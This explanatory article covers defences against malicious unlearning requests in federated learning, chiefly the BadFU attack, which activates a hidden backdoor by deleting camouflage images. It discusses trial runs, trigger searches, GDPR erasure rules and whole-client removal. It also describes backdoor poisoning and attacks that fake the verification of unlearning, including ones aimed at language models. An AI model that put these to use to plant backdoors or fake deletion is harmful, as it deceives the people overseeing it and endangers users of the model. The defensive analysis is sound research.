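A shared pattern can also have a harmless cause. All of a hospital's X-rays may carry the same scanner mark, and X-rays of unusual patients may look very different from the federation's average. An auditor could reduce false alarms by checking the data the client is keeping. A scanner mark should appear throughout the hospital's images, with all kinds of labels. BadFU's trigger would appear on only a small part of the remaining images, all with the target label, which would be strong evidence of a backdoor.

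Someone has to see the images, however, which federated learning is meant to prevent. The federation could send an auditor to the hospital, or have the hospital run inspection software that reports only the results. A malicious hospital could give the software different images, so the inspection would have to use the committed data. Even when a request is honest, a patient who has just withdrawn consent may have their X-ray inspected once more.

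Inspecting a deletion request also can't establish whether it is safe. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), a paper on language models, cites a clean-deletion attack as a reason not to rely on auditing the forget set alone. It proposes that the requester supply only a name instead of a forget set, and that the provider work out what to remove.

A federation could adapt this by accepting a list of patients instead of a list of images and requiring the hospital to delete every record of each patient. The BadFU attacker adds the trigger to copies of its images, so a request to delete only the marked copies and keep the clean originals in training would look odd. An attacker could still delete both, but it would have to claim that hundreds of specific patients had withdrawn.

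### Running the deletion on a copy first

A server could first try the deletion on a copy of the model, compare the copy with the original, and deploy it only if it passes. Lu and colleagues similarly propose monitoring the global model during training and after unlearning, and removing any backdoor before sending the model to clients. No published test of a complete trial run against BadFU has been found, but Lu and colleagues' results show what some of the comparisons would reveal.

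The table gives the changes after a deletion request from the attacker and after one from an honest client. All results use the BadNets trigger, with SimpleNN for MNIST and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Who asked, and unlearning method | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Change in ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Attacker, retraining | +0.2 | +72.9 |
| MNIST | Attacker, FedEraser | −0.2 | +66.3 |
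| MNIST | Honest client, method not stated | −0.5 | −10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Attacker, retraining | −0.9 | +77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Attacker, FedEraser | −1.7 | +69.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Honest client, method not stated | −3.6 | −11.3 |

On both datasets, clean accuracy fell more after the honest client's deletion request than after the malicious one, so a server that blocked deletions causing a large drop would have stopped the honest client first. The comparison is rough because the honest client may have deleted more data, but it shows that clean accuracy can't be the main test for malicious requests.

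The attack success rate (ASR) clearly distinguishes the two requests, but a tester must know the trigger to measure it. Judging from how the attack works, a trial run might distinguish them without knowing the trigger in two ways.

#### Testing the new model on the deleted images

The images in BadFU's forget set contain the trigger, so the auditor can test the model on them before and after deletion. For example, the forget set might contain 100 camouflage images from CIFAR-10, ten from each class. The original model was trained on these images with their true labels, so it should classify most of them correctly. The retrained model has an attack success rate of about 99%, so it would classify roughly 89 of the 90 images from other classes as the target class, leaving only about 11 of the 100 classified correctly.

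After an honest request, a retrained model with a clean accuracy of 84% would classify about 84 of 100 deleted images correctly, and its mistakes would fall into several classes. The gap is so large that the test should still work with a weaker backdoor. The lowest ASR that Lu and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 with the BadNets trigger is 49%, after FedEraser. At that rate, the model would still assign about 44 of the 90 images to the target class.

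Errors concentrated in one class are a better warning sign than low accuracy, because some approximate unlearning methods may lower accuracy even when the request is legitimate.

The hospital could run this test on its own computers and return only the counts, if it could prove that it had used the committed images. It would have to keep the images until the trial finished, which would delay the deletion. The check would fail against the clean-deletion attacks and probably against the Fusion backdoor, because neither needs a trigger in the forget set.

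#### Searching both models for a trigger

Without the deleted images, the server could look for a pattern that works on the new model but not on the old one. Let $M_0$ be the model before the deletion and $M_1$ the copy after it. For a small pattern $\tau$ and a class $y$, the server would measure

$$G(\tau,y) = P\big(M_1(x+\tau)=y\big) - P\big(M_0(x+\tau)=y\big)$$

over test images that don't belong to class $y$, and search for the pattern that makes $G$ largest. For BadFU's real trigger on CIFAR-10 with retraining, $G$ is 0.993 − 0.216, or about 0.78. After the honest request it is −0.11.

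Some false alarms in a search of one model may come from patterns that fool any ordinary classifier, and subtracting the old model's result should remove these. But the search might still miss the real trigger, as Neural Cleanse did on a federated model. The server would also need to run the search after a number of honest deletions to learn how large $G$ normally gets.

If an attacker spread its deletions over many requests, each request might change the model only slightly. BAMU's backdoor, for example, had barely appeared when half of its camouflage was gone. The server should therefore also compare each new model with the one from before that client's first request.

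#### What a trial run costs and what it misses

If the copy passes, it becomes the new global model, so the server doesn't have to unlearn twice. The trial adds only testing and delay. A federation can't run it in secret, because clients take part in the unlearning rounds and receive the intermediate models. The federation can only keep the new model out of use until it passes, for example by having hospitals continue to diagnose patients with the old one.

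FedMUA is much harder to detect this way because its only sign is a changed prediction for the victim. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, ordinary unlearning alone caused errors on 4.4% of the victims. At that rate, an honest deletion would produce about 44 new errors per 1,000 records, and one malicious error would be hard to pick out among them.

The server also can't assume that the deletion happened. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) presents two attacks that make a model's outputs look as if it had forgotten something. One changes only the final classifier, and the other doesn't change the model at all. The paper concludes that no existing verification method is both accurate and widely applicable. In these attacks the provider cheats, but if clients carry out the deletion in a federation, they would have the same opportunity.

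The next table sets out what each check would probably do against each attack. All the entries are inferences from the attacks' designs.

| Check | BadFU | Clean-deletion attacks | FedMUA | Fusion backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the client trained on the forget set | Request passes | Usually passes; may fail for UNCLEAN | Fails if the request contains altered samples | Probably passes |
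| Inspection of the forget set | Shared trigger visible | No sign | Altered records may stand out | Probably no sign |
| New model's predictions on the forget set | Errors pile up in one class | Accuracy may fall, without pointing to the target | Little sign expected | Probably no sign |
| Trigger search over both models | Might find the trigger | Might find the trigger | Nothing to find | Might find the trigger |

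### When a server may refuse

Refusing a suspected BadFU deletion request would keep the backdoor masked, but the backdoor samples would stay in the training data. Refusal could also deny a real person their legal right to deletion, so the federation needs to know who made the request before refusing it.

Article 17 of the GDPR, as adopted in 2016, gives the right to erasure to the data subject, the person whom the data describes. The right applies, for example, when the data is no longer needed, when the person withdraws consent and there is no other legal basis for using the data, or when the data was used unlawfully. Exceptions include legal claims, some public health purposes, and scientific research that erasure would seriously impair.

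A hospital therefore has no right of its own to erasure under Article 17. It is normally a controller, an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, so it has a duty to honour its patients' requests. Whether it can withdraw 850 X-rays for its own reasons depends on its agreement with the federation. When the client is a phone, however, its user may well be the data subject.

Under Article 12, a controller with reasonable doubts about a requester's identity may ask for the additional information it needs to confirm it. The controller may refuse a request or charge a reasonable fee if it can show that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", in particular because it is repetitive. It normally has one month to report what it has done, with up to two more for complex or numerous requests. If it takes no action, it must give its reasons within the first month and tell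 the person how to complain or go to court. Under Article 83, breaches of these rights can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These rules allow some of the checks. A federation's agreement can require a hospital to confirm which patients have asked for erasure, and a trial run that takes a few days should fit within the month. But an alarm from an unreliable backdoor detector would be weak evidence that a request is manifestly unfounded. A patient's request can be valid even if a malicious hospital is using it as cover.

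Article 17 of the GDPR requires the erasure of personal data but doesn't mention trained models. A federation's duty to unlearn depends on whether its model still contains personal data, which may vary between models. The article also doesn't prescribe an unlearning method, so a server operator who suspects an attack can look for a safer way to carry out the deletion instead of refusing it.

### Adding noise or repairing the model

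Lu and colleagues suggest that the server could add random noise during unlearning, as in differential privacy, but warn that this would reduce the model's accuracy. Their experiment with SIFU casts doubt on this defense, because BadFU worked despite the added noise. The noise hides the deleted data's remaining influence, but BadFU's backdoor comes from data that the client keeps.

Another option is to grant the request and then repair the damage. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*. In the attack they study, someone requests the deletion of topics whose internal representations overlap with those of a protected topic, so that the model forgets both. Their defence identifies the protected topics at risk before the deletion and restores them afterwards.

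In one test, with Llama-3.1-8B and gradient ascent, the attack lowered the score for knowledge of the protected topics from 0.84 to 0.50, and the repair brought it back to 0.80. But the repair also raised the score for the topics that the model was supposed to forget, from 0.38 after the deletion to 0.59, so it partly reversed the deletion. A federation that repaired its model after a suspicious request could, in the same way, partly restore patients' data that it had deleted. It would also have no list of what to protect, because it doesn't know the trigger.

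### Deleting all of the client's data

A federation could instead answer a suspicious partial request by removing everything the client contributed. In BadFU, this would remove the backdoor samples along with the camouflage. This remedy is inferred from the attack's design, and no one appears to have tested it on BadFU. However, there is good evidence that removing a known attacker's whole contribution removes an ordinary backdoor. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, subtracting the attacker's updates and then repairing the model worked about as well as retraining, leaving backdoor success rates of 0% to 7.5%.

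That method runs entirely on the server, which is useful when a client can't be trusted to cooperate. The server stores only one running total of updates per client and needs some unlabelled data without the trigger. But Wu and colleagues tested it with IID data, and it won't work under secure aggregation.

Wu and colleagues assume that the server has already identified the attacker. A federation could remove whole clients without proving that they are malicious if its members agreed in advance that a client must either pass the audit or withdraw completely. This would satisfy the patients who asked for erasure, since their data would be removed along with the rest of the client's data. It should also work against FedMUA and the clean-deletion attacks if the server retrains, because nothing from the malicious client would remain. The server would have to remove every client involved to stop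 the Fusion backdoor.

Removing a whole client could harm honest participants. If five hospitals hold equal amounts of data, removing one takes away a fifth of the training set. If that hospital treats most of the patients with a rare disease, the model may become much worse for them, and the hospital may have failed the audit only because its patients were unusual. An honest hospital might also hesitate to pass on a patient's request if an alarm could end its participation. Whole-client removal therefore makes more sense after a failed trial run than as an automatic response to every partial request.

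The removal method also matters. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, introduced HF-KCU, a fast, approximate removal method based on influence functions. In their backdoor test on CIFAR-10, one of ten clients was malicious and had poisoned half of its data. They compared using HF-KCU to remove that client with removing it by full retraining.

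| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 72.65% | 84.35% | – |
| After HF-KCU | 72.61% | 71.37% | 4.34 seconds |
| After full retraining | 72.58% | 9.64% | 1,867.89 seconds |

HF-KCU was about 430 times faster than retraining, but it reduced ASR by only about a sixth as much. Mahdavi and colleagues call it a first line of defence, with retraining to follow. However, the backdoor still worked on 71% of triggered inputs, so the model wouldn't be safe to use until it was retrained. The result may be weak because the algorithm limits the size of the client's correction and then multiplies it by the client's weight in the average, roughly 0.1.

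The usual measures of unlearning wouldn't have revealed the remaining backdoor. In a separate test without a backdoor, the success rate of membership inference attacks was 0.499 for HF-KCU and 0.500 for retraining, and HF-KCU's accuracy was within a point of the retrained model's. A server operator who relied on such figures could conclude that a malicious client's influence had been removed when most of the backdoor was still there. Because the operator usually doesn't know the trigger and so can't measure the backdoor's success rate, full retraining without the client is the safer choice.
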